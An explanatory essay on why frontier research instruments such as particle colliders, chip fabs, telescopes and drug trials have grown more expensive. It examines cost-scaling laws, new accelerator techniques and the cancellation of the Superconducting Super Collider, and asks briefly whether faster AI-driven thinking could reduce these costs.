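# The rising cost of frontier research instruments, and whether faster AI thinking can reduce it

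## What does it mean for a research frontier to get more expensive?

Frontier research instruments are the machines, factories and trials that scientists and engineers need to get results nobody has got before. In particle physics the instrument is a collider, which accelerates two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together. In chipmaking it is a fab, a factory that prints circuits onto silicon wafers. A fab makes chips for sale, but it also shows a company whether a new generation of chips works when made in large numbers. Fusion researchers build machines that hold gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to merge, as they do in the sun, and drug companies run trials in which hundreds or thousands of patients take an experimental medicine. Over the past half century, the next step in each of these fields has become much more expensive, even after adjusting for inflation.

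"Cost" can mean several sums. Capital cost is the money an organisation spends to build and equip a facility before it produces anything. Running costs are the electricity, wages and repairs that keep the facility going afterwards. Frontier cost is the price of the instrument or trial needed to get a result nobody has obtained before. Replication cost is today's price for reaching a level of performance that was once the frontier.

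Frontier cost and replication cost can move in opposite directions, as they have in chipmaking for decades. A phone that sells for a few hundred dollars now has more computing power than the supercomputers of the 1980s, but the factory that makes its processor costs several times what a leading factory cost in the 1990s. The claim that technology keeps getting cheaper is usually about replication cost, so it is compatible with worries about the frontier cost of big science.

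### Why price tags mislead

The prices of a collider finished in 1960 and one finished in 2000 are hard to compare because the value of money changed and the machines do very different amounts of work. Physicists usually measure what a collider can do by its collision energy, the total energy available when two particles collide, in GeV (billions of electronvolts) or TeV (thousands of GeV). In *Does Accelerator-Based Particle Physics Have a Future?*, the accelerator physicist Maury Tigner (2001) reported that the cost per GeV of proton machines fell about tenfold over forty years, without adjusting for inflation, while the highest energy available rose almost 2,000-fold. The total a government has to pay for a machine at the highest energy therefore rose about 200-fold.

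Tigner attributes a factor of ten in the 200-fold increase to inflation, which leaves a real increase of about 20-fold per machine. That allowance looks high, because American consumer prices rose a little under sixfold between 1960 and 2000, which would put the real increase nearer 35-fold. In real terms, then, a unit of collision energy became something like 60 to 100 times cheaper, while the machine at the frontier became 20 to 35 times more expensive. Tigner calls dollars per GeV a gross oversimplification, because the reactions that physicists look for become rarer as the energy goes up. A higher-energy machine therefore has to produce far more collisions as well as more energetic ones, and dollars per GeV doesn't account for the extra collisions.

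Two laboratories can also estimate the cost of the same machine in good faith and differ by a factor of two. The US Department of Energy requires its science facilities to report a total project cost, which includes components, buildings, labour, earlier research and engineering design, management, overheads, expected price rises during construction and a reserve for things that go wrong. European laboratories more often quote only the industrial contracts for the major items and the associated labour. *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators* (Shiltsev, 2014) puts the American figure at 2.0 to 2.5 times the European one for the same project. Negotiators had to work out this difference when the United States discussed joining several international machines. Shiltsev's source for the range is a private communication from a colleague, Peter Garbincius, so outsiders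 cannot check the calculation, but the number of items missing from the European figure makes a gap of that size plausible.

In 2013, for example, the designers of the International Linear Collider, a proposed machine about 34 km long, priced it at $7.8 billion. Shiltsev restated that price under American accounting conventions, in 2014 dollars, as $13–19 billion. One year's inflation explains almost none of the difference. The lower figure covers materials and services, and the designers separately counted about 13,000 person-years of work by scientists, engineers and technicians.

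A project's cost also depends on what it inherits. In 2009, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, put the cost of its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at 6.5 billion Swiss francs. That figure excludes overheads, research and development, the existing smaller accelerators that feed the ring, and the 27 km tunnel, which CERN had already dug for an earlier machine. A laboratory building the same collider from scratch would have to pay for all of these.

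DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, estimate that each approved drug costs its developer $2,558 million in 2013 dollars, with the cost of the many failed candidates spread over the few successes. Companies paid out only $1,395 million of that. The rest is the return their investors could have earned elsewhere during the years of waiting, which economists call the cost of capital. (This is unrelated to capital cost in the sense used above.) Ten companies supplied the underlying data in confidence, and drug companies help to fund the centre at Tufts University that runs these studies. Critics have disputed the level of the estimates for years, but the trend is more reliable because the same group has used much the same method in four successive studies.

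### The pattern across fields

Gordon Moore, co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, said in a September 1997 interview (Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*) that the company's newest fabs cost $2.5–2.7 billion each. He recalled that people once thought only a couple of companies would ever be able to afford a billion-dollar factory, but "now we all build them."

Based on announced plans, a new chip plant costs roughly $12 billion to $25 billion. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, is to spend a further $100 billion on four more plants in Arizona, or $25 billion each, according to the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The trade journalist Sebastian Gerstl, in *TSMC Plans to Start Construction of 1.4nm Fab on November 5*, reports a total of $49 billion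 for four plants in Taichung, Taiwan, or about $12 billion each. Both totals are planned spending, and the final costs could differ.

| Field | Earlier figure | Recent figure | What the money is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip fab | $2.5–2.7 billion (Intel, 1997) | $12–25 billion (TSMC, announced plans) | Dollars of the day | Scientific American; Department of Commerce; Gerstl |
| Collider | $0.8–1.2 billion (RHIC, 1999) | $7–11 billion (LHC, 2009) | 2014 dollars, total project cost | Shiltsev |
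| Approved drug | About $179 million (1970s approvals) | $2,558 million (2005–2013 approvals) | 2013 dollars, with failures and cost of capital | DiMasi and colleagues |
| Fusion machine | No comparable figure | No single agreed price (ITER) | See below | |

Some rows are more reliable than others. The drug row is the most consistent. Its early figure is derived from the increases that DiMasi and colleagues report between successive studies, which multiply to a little over fourteenfold. The collider row compares two machines whose costs were counted the same way and which both reused an old tunnel, but they are only ten years apart. One of them, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island, was also built to collide heavy nuclei such as gold and was never the highest-energy machine of its day. Tigner's figures, which span forty years, are a better guide to the long-term trend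 in colliders.

This treatment is hard to apply to fusion. ITER, the large experimental reactor under construction in southern France, belongs to a partnership of more than thirty countries. The partners contribute most of it as finished components and pay their own manufacturers in their own currencies, so nobody keeps a single ledger for the whole machine. ITER was also among the projects that led American officials to examine the difference between the two styles of accounting.

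Fabs have become much more expensive, but at well under half the speed implied by Rock's law, a rule that people in the industry often quote. Under this rule, which Gordon Moore credited to the Intel board member Arthur Rock, the cost of a fab doubles every four years. Starting from the 1997 price in the fab row, that would put a fab at nearly $400 billion by 2026. The actual price has doubled between two and just over three times since 1997, and general inflation accounts for about one of those doublings.

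### Thinking and apparatus

Research requires thinking as well as equipment. Somebody has to choose the question, design the machine, write its software and interpret the data. AI systems now do a growing share of that work, faster than people and for less money. If thinking becomes cheap and fast, will expensive instruments still determine how fast discoveries are made?

One view is that building and testing must limit how much time faster thinking can save. A designer who finishes in an hour instead of a year still has to wait for the tunnel, the factory or the patient, and that wait soon makes up nearly all the remaining time. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The opposing view is that better thinking changes what people need to build. Researchers might find a cheaper way to accelerate a particle, or drop a hopeless drug before the expensive trial begins.

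Economists have measured research effort more carefully than the cost of apparatus. *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats long-run growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. In nearly all the industries, products and firms it examines, research effort rose substantially while productivity fell sharply. The best-known example is Moore's law. Doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and development by the wage of skilled workers. Their count therefore reflects some spending on laboratory equipment, but not the capital cost of a fab. The findings are about research effort, and citing them as evidence that instruments are getting more expensive stretches them.

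If progress has slowed because each step takes 18 times the effort, AI that supplies the effort cheaply is close to an ideal remedy, but it helps much less if the cause is that each step needs a $20 billion building. Chipmaking has had both problems at once. In 1997 Intel expected to spend about $2.5 billion on research and development, roughly the price of one of its new plants. In the Scientific American interview, Moore said that advances its engineers had once made "relatively casually" now took teams of PhDs.

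Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, they built a 45-year record of patenting by all US firms and found that patents per unit of research input have risen. They argue that growth has weakened instead, since firms with the same growth in patents now grow more slowly than they used to. This is a real challenge to Bloom and colleagues' interpretation, though a patent is a loose measure of an idea. A company can file more patents because each covers a smaller step, or because its lawyers are more eager to file. The dispute doesn't affect the table above, because neither side tried to estimate the cost of a collider or a fab.

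### Three sources of cost

The savings that cheap AI thinking could bring depend on why an instrument is expensive. Part of the cost comes from physical constraints, which no design can avoid because they are set by laws of nature or the pace of natural processes. For example, finding out how a whisky tastes after twelve years in the cask takes twelve years. Waiting of this kind is called serial time, because filling a hundred casks at once would not give the answer any sooner.

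Other costs are technique-dependent, meaning that they follow from the best method now known and would fall if somebody found a better one. Washing a family's clothes, for example, took most of a day because people did it by hand, until the washing machine arrived. Accelerators have many technique-dependent costs. Tigner gives the example of the superconducting wire in their magnets, which cost about $3 per kiloamp-metre (enough wire to carry a thousand amps over one metre) in 1982 and $1 by 2001. Tigner puts the fall at more than fivefold after inflation.

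Organisational costs come from management, funding, politics or regulation, not from the apparatus. For example, a couple who wait five months for planning permission to extend their kitchen bear the cost of a delay that no bricklayer could have shortened.

It is easy to misclassify a cost, and experts have often warned against blaming physics too soon. Robert Noyce, Intel's other co-founder, wrote in 1977 that economics was more likely than physics to limit the shrinking of circuits. Schaller (1996), in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*, quotes him at the start of a discussion of the industry's costs. Tigner took a similar view of colliders in 2001, blaming the slowdown on money and on the way physicists organised their work. The technical limits lay at tens of TeV for electrons and similar particles and at hundreds of TeV for protons, far above the 1 TeV per beam of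 the most powerful machine of the time.

The headings also overlap. A cost that depends on technique falls only if somebody looks for a better technique, and whether anybody looks is an organisational matter. Tigner reports that about 1% of the resources of American high-energy physics went into new ways of building accelerators in 1980. Twenty years later the share was a little over 3%, and very few university physics departments regarded the work as respectable physics.

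## Which physical laws fix the size of a collider or a telescope, and can a new technique get round them?

Two formulas largely determine how big a collider has to be. One gives the radius at which magnets can bend a fast particle's path, and the other gives the energy the particle loses as it turns. Engineers can't change the formulas, but they can change some of the quantities in them, such as the strength of the magnets or the kind of particle. A simpler rule links the sharpness of a telescope's image to the width of its mirror.

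### Proton rings and magnets

A ring lets a laboratory use the same accelerating equipment many times over. The particles gain a little energy on every lap, and magnets steer them round to the start again. A magnetic field pushes a moving charged particle sideways with a force equal to charge × speed × field. To stay on a circle, the particle needs a sideways force equal to momentum × speed ÷ radius. Speed appears in both expressions and cancels, so momentum equals charge × field × radius. For a proton, in convenient units, that becomes:

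momentum in TeV = 0.3 × field in tesla × bending radius in km

The 0.3 comes from the speed of light. At these speeds, a proton's momentum in TeV is almost equal to its energy. For comparison, hospital MRI scanners usually have fields of 1.5 or 3 tesla.

The LHC's main magnets reach 8.3 tesla and its bending radius is about 2.8 km. Multiplying 0.3 by 8.3 by 2.8 gives 7 TeV, the design energy of each beam. A circle of that radius is just under 18 km around. The tunnel is 27 km long because the ring also needs room for detectors, accelerating equipment and the magnets that focus the beam.

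A 100 TeV collider needs 50 TeV in each beam. With the LHC's magnets, its bending radius would be 20 km and its tunnel about 190 km long, if the other equipment took up the same share of the ring as in the LHC. CERN's study of such a machine assumes 16-tesla magnets, which would let it fit into a 91 km tunnel.

The field a magnet can reach depends on technique. Superconducting wire carries current without resistance, but only up to a certain field. The niobium-titanium wire in the LHC is close to its limit, and stronger magnets need other materials, such as a brittle compound of niobium and tin. In *On the Feasibility of Future Colliders* (2022), Roser, Brinkmann and colleagues estimated what such magnets would cost. They were a task force for Snowmass, a planning exercise in which American particle physicists compare possible future projects.

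By their rule, the cost of a ring's magnets is proportional to the total magnet length times the field to the power of 0.8. Doubling the field halves the length needed for a given energy, so the magnets cost only 13% less. Even that saving depends on research succeeding in making magnets cheaper. Niobium-tin magnets currently cost about twice as much per kilometre as they would under the rule, so doubling the field today would shorten the tunnel but make the magnets cost more overall.

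### Electron rings and radiation

Electrons have a different problem. A charged particle gives off light, called synchrotron radiation, whenever its path bends. For an electron, the loss on each lap is:

loss in GeV = 0.0000000885 × (energy in GeV)⁴ ÷ bending radius in km

One of the colliders in CERN's plans would store electrons and positrons (the electron's positively charged antiparticle) at 182.5 GeV per beam. In a ring with a bending radius of 10 km, each particle would lose nearly 10 GeV per lap, more than 5% of its energy, and make over 3,000 laps a second. The accelerating equipment would have to replace all the lost energy.

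The designers limit the radiated power to 50 MW per beam, so they have to store fewer particles as the energy goes up. Roser and colleagues note that the collision rate therefore falls roughly as the cube of the energy. A wider ring reduces the radiation, but to double the energy while losing the same fraction of it on each lap, builders would need a ring eight times as wide.

The loss also falls with the fourth power of the particle's mass. A proton is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, so at the same energy and radius it radiates about 11 trillion times less. An LHC proton loses roughly a billionth of its energy per lap. But the smaller particles that make up a proton share its energy, and each collision involves only one or two of them. Roser and colleagues therefore put a 100 TeV proton collider in the same class as machines that collide electrons or similar particles at 10 to 15 TeV.

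At high enough energies, radiation limits proton colliders too. Shiltsev (2017), in *Considerations on Energy Frontier Colliders After LHC*, concluded that circular proton colliders cannot go beyond 100 TeV because they would radiate too much power. That limit applies to rings of a plausible size. Roser and colleagues assessed a proposal for a 500 TeV ring under the Gulf of Mexico, 2,100 km in circumference, with weak 3.2-tesla magnets. Its proponents estimated the cost at $35.4 billion, while the task force put it above $80 billion.

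Electrons can avoid most of the radiation if they travel in a straight line. A linear collider fires two beams at each other from opposite ends. Each particle passes through the accelerating equipment only once, so the collider's length depends on the gradient, the energy gained per metre. The superconducting cavities of the proposed International Linear Collider (ILC) provide about 30 million volts per metre, so a 250 GeV version needs at least 8 km of them. The full design is 20.5 km long. CLIC, a rival design from CERN with copper cavities, reaches about 100 million volts per metre.

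### Mirrors

Light spreads when it passes through an opening, and it spreads more through a narrow one. The smallest angle a telescope can distinguish, in radians, is 1.22 × wavelength ÷ mirror diameter. For green light and the 39 m mirror of the Extremely Large Telescope (ELT), under construction in Chile, that is about the width of a coin seen from 1,500 km away. A telescope on the ground gets near this limit only if it corrects for atmospheric blurring. A wider mirror also collects more light, in proportion to its area, so astronomers can study fainter objects.

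Astronomers describe the cost of telescopes as a constant multiplied by the diameter to some power. If the cost simply followed the area of the mirror, the power would be 2. A larger telescope also needs a larger dome and a stiffer frame, whose volumes grow more like the cube of the diameter. Grosson, Lokhorst and McConnachie (2026), in *Exploring the trade-space of distributed aperture telescopes for faint-object spectroscopy*, fitted the power separately for three kinds of telescope:

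| Kind of telescope | Fitted power | Cost increase if the diameter doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Single mirror | 2.5 ± 0.2 | 5.7 times |
| Mirror made of segments | 2.0 ± 0.3 | 4 times |
| Array of small telescopes | 1.81 ± 0.1 | 3.5 times |

(For an array, "diameter" means that of a single mirror with the same total area.)

Engineers disagree about whether new technology can change the power. According to *Genesis of the James Webb Space Telescope Architecture* (2025), an account of how designers chose the telescope's layout, new technology lowers the constant but does not change the power. The lower figure for segmented mirrors would be an exception, but it is based on seven telescopes, three of them unfinished, and its error range meets the one for single mirrors at 2.3.

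The three unfinished telescopes also show that diameter alone is a poor predictor of cost. The ELT is the largest and the cheapest, at $1.6 billion in 2025 dollars. The Thirty Meter Telescope is expected to cost $3.0 billion and the 25 m Giant Magellan Telescope $2.6 billion.

An earlier forecast was far too low. Meinel (1979), in *Cost Scaling Laws Applicable To Very Large Optical Telescopes*, found that cost rose with roughly the square of the diameter for telescopes of up to 5 m, and predicted that a 25 m telescope would cost $130 million. That is a little under $600 million in 2025 dollars, less than a quarter of the current figure for the Giant Magellan.

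Arrays of small telescopes offer a way round part of the problem. Grosson and colleagues simulated an array of 500 half-metre telescopes that would cost $60 million to build from catalogue parts. In their simulation, it matched a five-hour observation of a faint galaxy by one of the 8.2 m telescopes of the Very Large Telescope in Chile, each of which cost about $500 million in 2025 dollars. Some of the other arrays they tried would have cost more than one of the 8.2 m telescopes.

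Adding up the images from small telescopes collects more light but doesn't make the picture sharper, because each mirror is still only half a metre wide. An array like this is useful for studying big, dim galaxies, but it can't replace the ELT where fine detail matters.

### The cost of a whole collider

Telescope costs rise faster than the diameter, whereas collider costs rise more slowly than the energy. Shiltsev, whose 2014 paper supplied the comparison of American and European accounting, also fitted a cost formula to 17 large accelerators. Some of these exist and others got no further than a careful estimate. In billions of 2014 dollars, the total project cost (TPC) is:

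TPC = α√(L/10 km) + β√(E/1 TeV) + γ√(P/100 MW)

L is the total length of tunnel, E the collision energy and P the electric power the site needs. The coefficients α and γ are both $2 billion. β depends on the technology: $1 billion for ordinary magnets, $2 billion for superconducting magnets, $8 billion for ordinary accelerating cavities and $10 billion for superconducting ones. Cavities cost more per unit of energy because a linear machine needs them along nearly its whole length, while a ring uses the same few over and over.

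The formula matches the 17 machines to within about 30%. The results below are for two proton rings with superconducting magnets: the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, which Congress cancelled in 1993, and a 100 TeV ring.

| Part of the cost (billions of 2014 dollars) | US collider: 87 km, 40 TeV, 100 MW | New ring: 100 km, 100 TeV, 400 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnels and buildings | 5.9 | 6.3 |
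| Magnets and other accelerator parts | 12.6 | 20.0 |
| Power supply and infrastructure | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Total | 20.5 | 30.3 |

The new ring has two and a half times the energy and costs about one and a half times as much, so the cost per TeV falls from about $510 million to $300 million. This is partly because a large collider, like a small one, needs only one management team, one design effort and one set of smaller accelerators to feed it.

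The US collider was among the 17 machines used to derive the formula, so a good match with Shiltsev's own range of $19–25 billion is only weak evidence for it. Roser and colleagues provide stronger support. They repeated the exercise with about four dozen cost estimates and again found that square roots fit the costs. Their version gives about $32 billion in 2021 dollars for the 100 TeV ring, before any allowance for surprises or rising prices.

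The square roots are partly a simplification. In Shiltsev's original fit, the exponents for tunnel length and superconducting magnets were 0.55 and 0.46, close to a half, but the exponent for electric power was 1.0 ± 0.2, which would mean that doubling the power doubles the cost of supplying it. With the fitted exponents, the 100 TeV ring comes to about $21 billion and the US collider to about $12 billion. The second figure is far below Shiltsev's range for that machine, so the rounded formula seems to work better for large proton rings, but the results change so much with rounding that the formula is only a rough guide.

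Only the coefficient β depends on the accelerator technology. If the magnets for the 100 TeV ring were free, the tunnels and power supply would still cost about $10 billion. To bring the total below that, a new technique would have to shorten the tunnel or use less electricity. Shiltsev calculated that for a 100 TeV machine with 10 km of tunnel and 100 MW of power to cost $10 billion, β would have to fall to $0.6 billion, less than a third of its value for superconducting magnets. In 2014 the techniques that could reach that energy in 10 km cost at least 30 to 100 times too much.

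### Plasma in place of metal

Plasma wakefield acceleration is the leading candidate among those techniques. In an ordinary accelerator, radio waves inside a metal cavity push the particles. If the field is too strong, the metal sparks or stops superconducting. A plasma is a gas whose atoms have already lost electrons, so it can carry much stronger fields.

The method works in three steps:

1. A dense bunch of electrons, called the driver, shoots into the plasma and pushes the plasma's own electrons aside. The positive ions left behind are much heavier and hardly move.
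2. The ions pull the electrons back. The electrons overshoot, which creates a wave behind the driver, like the wake of a boat.
3. A second bunch of electrons follows close behind and gains energy from the strong electric field in the wave.

A laser pulse can also be the driver. Experiments have reached gradients of 100 billion volts per metre, over 3,000 times the gradient in the ILC's cavities.

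The method works badly for positrons. A plasma's negative particles are light and its positive ones are heavy, so a wake that suits electrons does not suit positrons. Nobody yet knows how to accelerate positrons this way both efficiently and in a tight beam. Adli, Appleby and colleagues (2025), in *HALHF*, propose a collider that avoids the problem by using plasma to take electrons to 375 GeV and ordinary copper cavities to take positrons to 41.7 GeV. The energy of a head-on collision is twice the square root of the product of the two beam energies, which here is 250 GeV, enough to produce large numbers of Higgs bosons.

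HALHF's unequal beams need 417 GeV in total to produce a 250 GeV collision, whereas two equal beams would need only 125 GeV each. The extra energy throws the products of each collision forward, so physicists would need a specially designed detector. The designers accept these drawbacks because plasma can accelerate electrons cheaply.

One driver bunch cannot supply all the energy, so the electrons pass through 48 plasma cells in a row, each with a fresh driver. Each cell is 7.8 m long and adds about 7.8 GeV. The site would be 4.9 km long, about a quarter as long as the ILC at the same collision energy.

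Lindstrøm, Adli and colleagues (2025), in *Updated Baseline Design for HALHF*, chose the settings with a Bayesian optimiser, a program that tries a design, updates its estimate of how the cost varies and uses that estimate to pick the next design. It varied 12 settings at once, including the number of plasma cells and the ratio between the two beam energies. The team wanted to minimise the cost of building the collider and running it until it had collected a set amount of data, including maintenance and a notional charge for carbon emissions. After 80 rounds the optimiser arrived at the same answer every time.

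The team then adjusted the result by hand, keeping the cost within 10% of the optimum. For example, they raised the electron energy from about 250 GeV to 375 GeV, which shortened the site and lowered the construction cost. They had fixed the plasma's density and gradient before the optimisation. They reduced the gradient from 6.4 billion to 1 billion volts per metre because the plasma section was so cheap that a stronger field would save little and make the machine harder to operate.

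Adli and colleagues estimate the construction cost at 3.8 billion Swiss francs in 2024 prices, give or take about 30%. They made no separate estimate of the staff needed for construction, so an American-style total, which includes staff, would be higher. The plasma modules account for about 0.5% of the cost, or about 5% with the equipment that guides beams between the cells. Most of the money goes on conventional parts such as tunnels, cooling, the positron accelerator and the machinery that makes the driver bunches. Better plasma cells could raise the energy of a later machine, but they would hardly make this one cheaper.

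The design also depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. Researchers have passed a beam from one plasma stage to another only once, and the fraction of the beam that got through was orders of magnitude too small. HALHF needs to pass a beam through 48 stages with almost no losses. The plasma cells would also have to withstand far more heat than any existing cell can. If the cells cannot be linked or cooled well enough, Adli and colleagues have no fallback.

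The collaboration plans a research programme of about 15 years, which would need 213 million francs and 341 person-years of work. Much of that time is for steps that must be done in order. The team has to make single cells work at high power before linking two of them, then link several, and then build a demonstration accelerator of about 50 GeV. Some of the delay is organisational. The collaboration has more than 60 members, but without students they probably amount to fewer than five full-time researchers. Apart from funding for research students, the project has essentially no research money of its own.

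### Muons, and how the options compare

Physicists could also use muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. A muon has 207 times the electron's mass, so at the same energy and radius it radiates nearly two billion times less. Like the electron, it has no smaller parts to share its energy. Muons can therefore circulate in a ring and still put their full energy into each collision. The same bending formula applies to muons and protons, which is why Shiltsev (2019), in *Electron Lenses, Tevatron and Selected Topics in Accelerators*, called a 14 TeV muon collider in the LHC tunnel an especially attractive idea.

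The Snowmass task force compared these options using a more detailed cost model with 30 inputs. In tests on six recent accelerators, the model's estimates were within 20% of the known costs. The task force also sorted each proposal into one of four tiers of technical risk, with tier 4 the riskiest. HALHF came too late to be included, but the task force did assess other plasma colliders.

| Proposal | Collision energy | Cost (2021 dollars) | Research before project start | Time to first results | Risk tier |
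|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILC | 0.25 TeV | $7–12 billion | 0–2 years | Under 12 years | 1 |
| CLIC (copper cavities) | 3 TeV | $18–30 billion | 3–5 years | 19–24 years | 1 |
| Muon collider | 3 TeV | $7–12 billion | Over 10 years | 19–24 years | 3 |
| Plasma, electron driver | 3 TeV | $12–30 billion | Over 10 years | 19–24 years | 4 |
| Plasma, laser driver | 3 TeV | $12–80 billion | Over 10 years | Over 25 years | 4 |
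| Muon collider | 10 TeV | $12–18 billion | Over 10 years | Over 25 years | 3 |
| Plasma, electron driver | 15 TeV | $18–50 billion | Over 10 years | Over 25 years | 4 |
| Proton ring | 100 TeV | $30–50 billion | Over 10 years | Over 25 years | 3 |

The costs come from Roser and colleagues and exclude contingency and future price rises. The times are counted from 2022 and assume that only technical work delays a project, so funding delays would add to them.

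On these figures, plasma was not clearly cheaper than copper cavities at 3 TeV. The range for laser-driven machines is so wide because the upper end is based on the price of today's research lasers and the lower end on what specialists hope to achieve. Today's lasers fall short of the required average power and pulse rate by several orders of magnitude. Roser and colleagues expect research to reduce the cost of new technologies, perhaps by large factors, so the upper figures may be too high.

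Plasma colliders would still need a lot of electricity. Reactions become rarer at higher energies, so the collision rate has to grow roughly as the square of the energy to compensate. The 15 TeV plasma designs would need about 620 MW with electron drivers and about 1,030 MW with lasers, compared with CERN's peak demand of about 230 MW with all its accelerators running. Most of the estimates for the proposed colliders came from their supporters, and Roser and colleagues warn that actual consumption could be higher.

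The muon collider looks like the best value at high energies, at less than half the price of the 100 TeV proton ring. Its main difficulty is that muons decay, on average after about two millionths of a second at rest. Relativity stretches this to about a tenth of a second at 5 TeV, but the early stages must be completed very quickly because the muons are still slow.

Operators would have to fire protons at a target to make the muons, gather the resulting spray into a narrow beam and accelerate it before too many of the muons decayed. The decays also produce neutrinos, which pass through rock and could push radiation above permitted limits where they reach the surface. Physicists have tested a single cell of the equipment that narrows the beam. The next step, a facility to narrow it in every direction and even out the muons' energies, would take about seven years and cost about $150 million.

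## Why was the Superconducting Super Collider cancelled, and who will pay for the next collider?

In the early 1990s the United States started building the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) at Waxahachie, Texas. It would have sent protons round an 87 km ring and collided them at 40 TeV, nearly three times the energy of the LHC. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after the federal government and the state of Texas had spent about $2 billion.

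The estimated cost had more than doubled in six years. In 1987 the Department of Energy told Congress that the collider would cost $4.4 billion. By 1989 the estimate was $5.9 billion, and a senior official said the department would build it for that price "or we are not going to build it at all", according to *Looking Back* (1993), an assessment that the American Institute of Physics published a week after the cancellation. Design changes soon raised the estimate to about $8 billion. In October 1993 Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, told Congress to expect a cost of just under $11 billion. That is about $18 billion in 2014 dollars, just below the $19–25 billion that Shiltsev gives for the finished machine.

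### Why the estimate rose

General inflation accounts for about $1.2 billion of the collider's cost increase from $4.4 billion to $11 billion. The largest technical item was a redesign, after it became clear in late 1989 that the collider might not produce collisions at the intended rate. Riordan (2016), a historian of science who has long studied the project, puts the cost of reducing that risk at roughly $2 billion. Inflation and the redesign together explain about half of the increase.

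Delays also added to the bill. Officials in Ronald Reagan's administration had insisted that the SSC would get new money, but Congress decides federal spending year by year. The collider had to compete with energy and water projects and usually got less than it needed. Each shortfall delayed work and raised the final cost.

Many physicists had wanted to build the SSC at Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago that already had accelerators, workshops and experienced staff. But the project was worth more than $5 billion and 2,000 jobs, too much to give to one state without a competition. The Department of Energy invited bids, and Texas won. Estimates of what the Fermilab site would have saved range from $495 million to $3.28 billion. The department's figures are at the low end and leave out the value of Fermilab's staff. Riordan and his co-authors put the saving at about $2 billion. Their figure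 compares the SSC with a collider that was never built, so it doesn't explain why the SSC's cost estimate grew, but it does show how much an organisational decision can add to the price of a machine.

The Texas laboratory had trouble attracting senior physicists and recruited many engineers from the shrinking defence industry. The physicists and engineers clashed over how to manage the work. The engineers were used to the formal system for tracking costs and schedules that the Department of Defense required on its large projects. The SSC had no such system at first, and managers got one running only after a new project manager arrived in 1992.

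By then many members of Congress thought the project was out of control. Congress's auditors issued several critical reports, including "Super Collider is Over Budget and Behind Schedule." Senator Malcolm Wallop, who supported the collider, suggested that the questionable spending might be a small part of the total. He thought it did so much damage because small scandals were about the only part of the programme that politicians could understand.

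### Why Congress stopped paying

Rising costs and poor management can't fully explain the cancellation, because the International Space Station had many of the same problems and Congress kept funding it. AIP attributes part of the difference to jobs. The space station supported far more of them, in more parts of the country, so more politicians had a reason to defend it.

The political climate had also changed. In 1989 the House of Representatives voted 331 to 92 to start construction. By 1993 the Cold War was over, the economy had been through a recession, and many voters wanted a smaller deficit. In the key House vote that year, 81 of the 113 new members who took part voted against the collider. Sherwood Boehlert, who helped lead the opposition, accepted that the science was good but said, "It simply is not affordable science."

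Riordan's *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider* (2000) emphasized the end of the Cold War. By 2016 Riordan had come to think that the SSC was too large and expensive for one country to pursue almost alone. The Reagan administration had launched it to restore American leadership in particle physics, which left other countries only the role of junior partners. Opponents in the House then complained repeatedly that hardly any foreign money had arrived.

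Memos that became public in 2014 persuaded him. Early in 1993, O'Leary circulated a draft letter in which President Clinton would ask Japan's prime minister for $1 billion. The National Security Council objected strongly, because the letter might suggest that the United States cared more about Japanese help with the collider than about other Japanese efforts, such as aid to Russia. Clinton never sent the letter. The money would have covered less than a tenth of the final cost estimate, but Riordan thinks it might have reassured enough members of the House to save the project.

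### Would a smaller collider have survived?

Riordan argues that a 20 TeV collider would probably have survived the budget cuts and found the Higgs boson long before CERN did. This particle is associated with the field that gives other fundamental particles their mass. Physicists wanted the SSC mainly to find it or, if it did not exist, whatever else gave those particles their mass.

In the 1980s nobody knew how heavy the Higgs boson was. Physicists thought they might need collisions of up to 2 TeV between the quarks and gluons that make up protons. Because these particles share the proton's energy, only about a tenth of the energy of a proton collision is available to make anything new. A 40 TeV machine would have provided about 4 TeV, a comfortable margin, while a 20 TeV machine would have provided about 2 TeV, leaving no margin. When the $2 billion redesign was under consideration, Wolfgang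 Panofsky, the founding director of the SLAC laboratory in California, suggested reducing the energy to 35 TeV, which would have saved hundreds of millions of dollars. But an expert panel unanimously backed the full 40 TeV in 1990.

There was also a political reason for choosing 40 TeV. CERN planned to put a 14 TeV proton collider in a tunnel it was already building, and at one time thought it could reach 18 TeV. If the Americans had settled for 20 TeV, Congress might have asked why they didn't join the European project. Riordan concludes that 40 TeV was mainly a political choice, although its supporters presented it as a scientific necessity.

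The LHC found the Higgs boson, at a mass of 125 GeV, with collisions of 7–8 TeV, so a 20 TeV machine would have been powerful enough. But few physicists seriously considered such a light Higgs boson until the late 1980s, as Riordan acknowledges, and by then they had committed to 40 TeV.

A 20 TeV machine probably wouldn't have been cheap either. By Shiltsev's formula, halving both the energy and the length of the ring reduces the cost by only a little over a quarter. If we apply that reduction to the 1993 estimate and subtract another $2 billion saved by building at Fermilab, the collider would still have cost about $6 billion. Riordan's other suggestion, a billion-dollar extension of existing facilities, looks easier to defend. In 1983 Fermilab proposed a 4–5 TeV collider for about $600 million. That design would probably have produced too few collisions to find the Higgs boson, but Riordan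 thinks a 6 TeV version proposed in 1988 would have found it.

### How CERN kept the LHC going

CERN already had a tunnel, a laboratory and a team of accelerator builders. The 27 km tunnel held the Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP) from 1989 to 2000 (CERN, *Projet du Futur Collisionneur Circulaire (FCC)*, 2026), and the LHC then replaced it.

The LHC still went over budget. In 1996 CERN expected it to cost 2.8 billion Swiss francs, and by 2009 the cost had risen to more than 4.3 billion, an increase of over half before adjusting for inflation. These figures include fewer costs than the 6.5 billion francs CERN gave for the project in 2009. With labour and the equipment supplied by partner countries, the total comes to nearly $10 billion.

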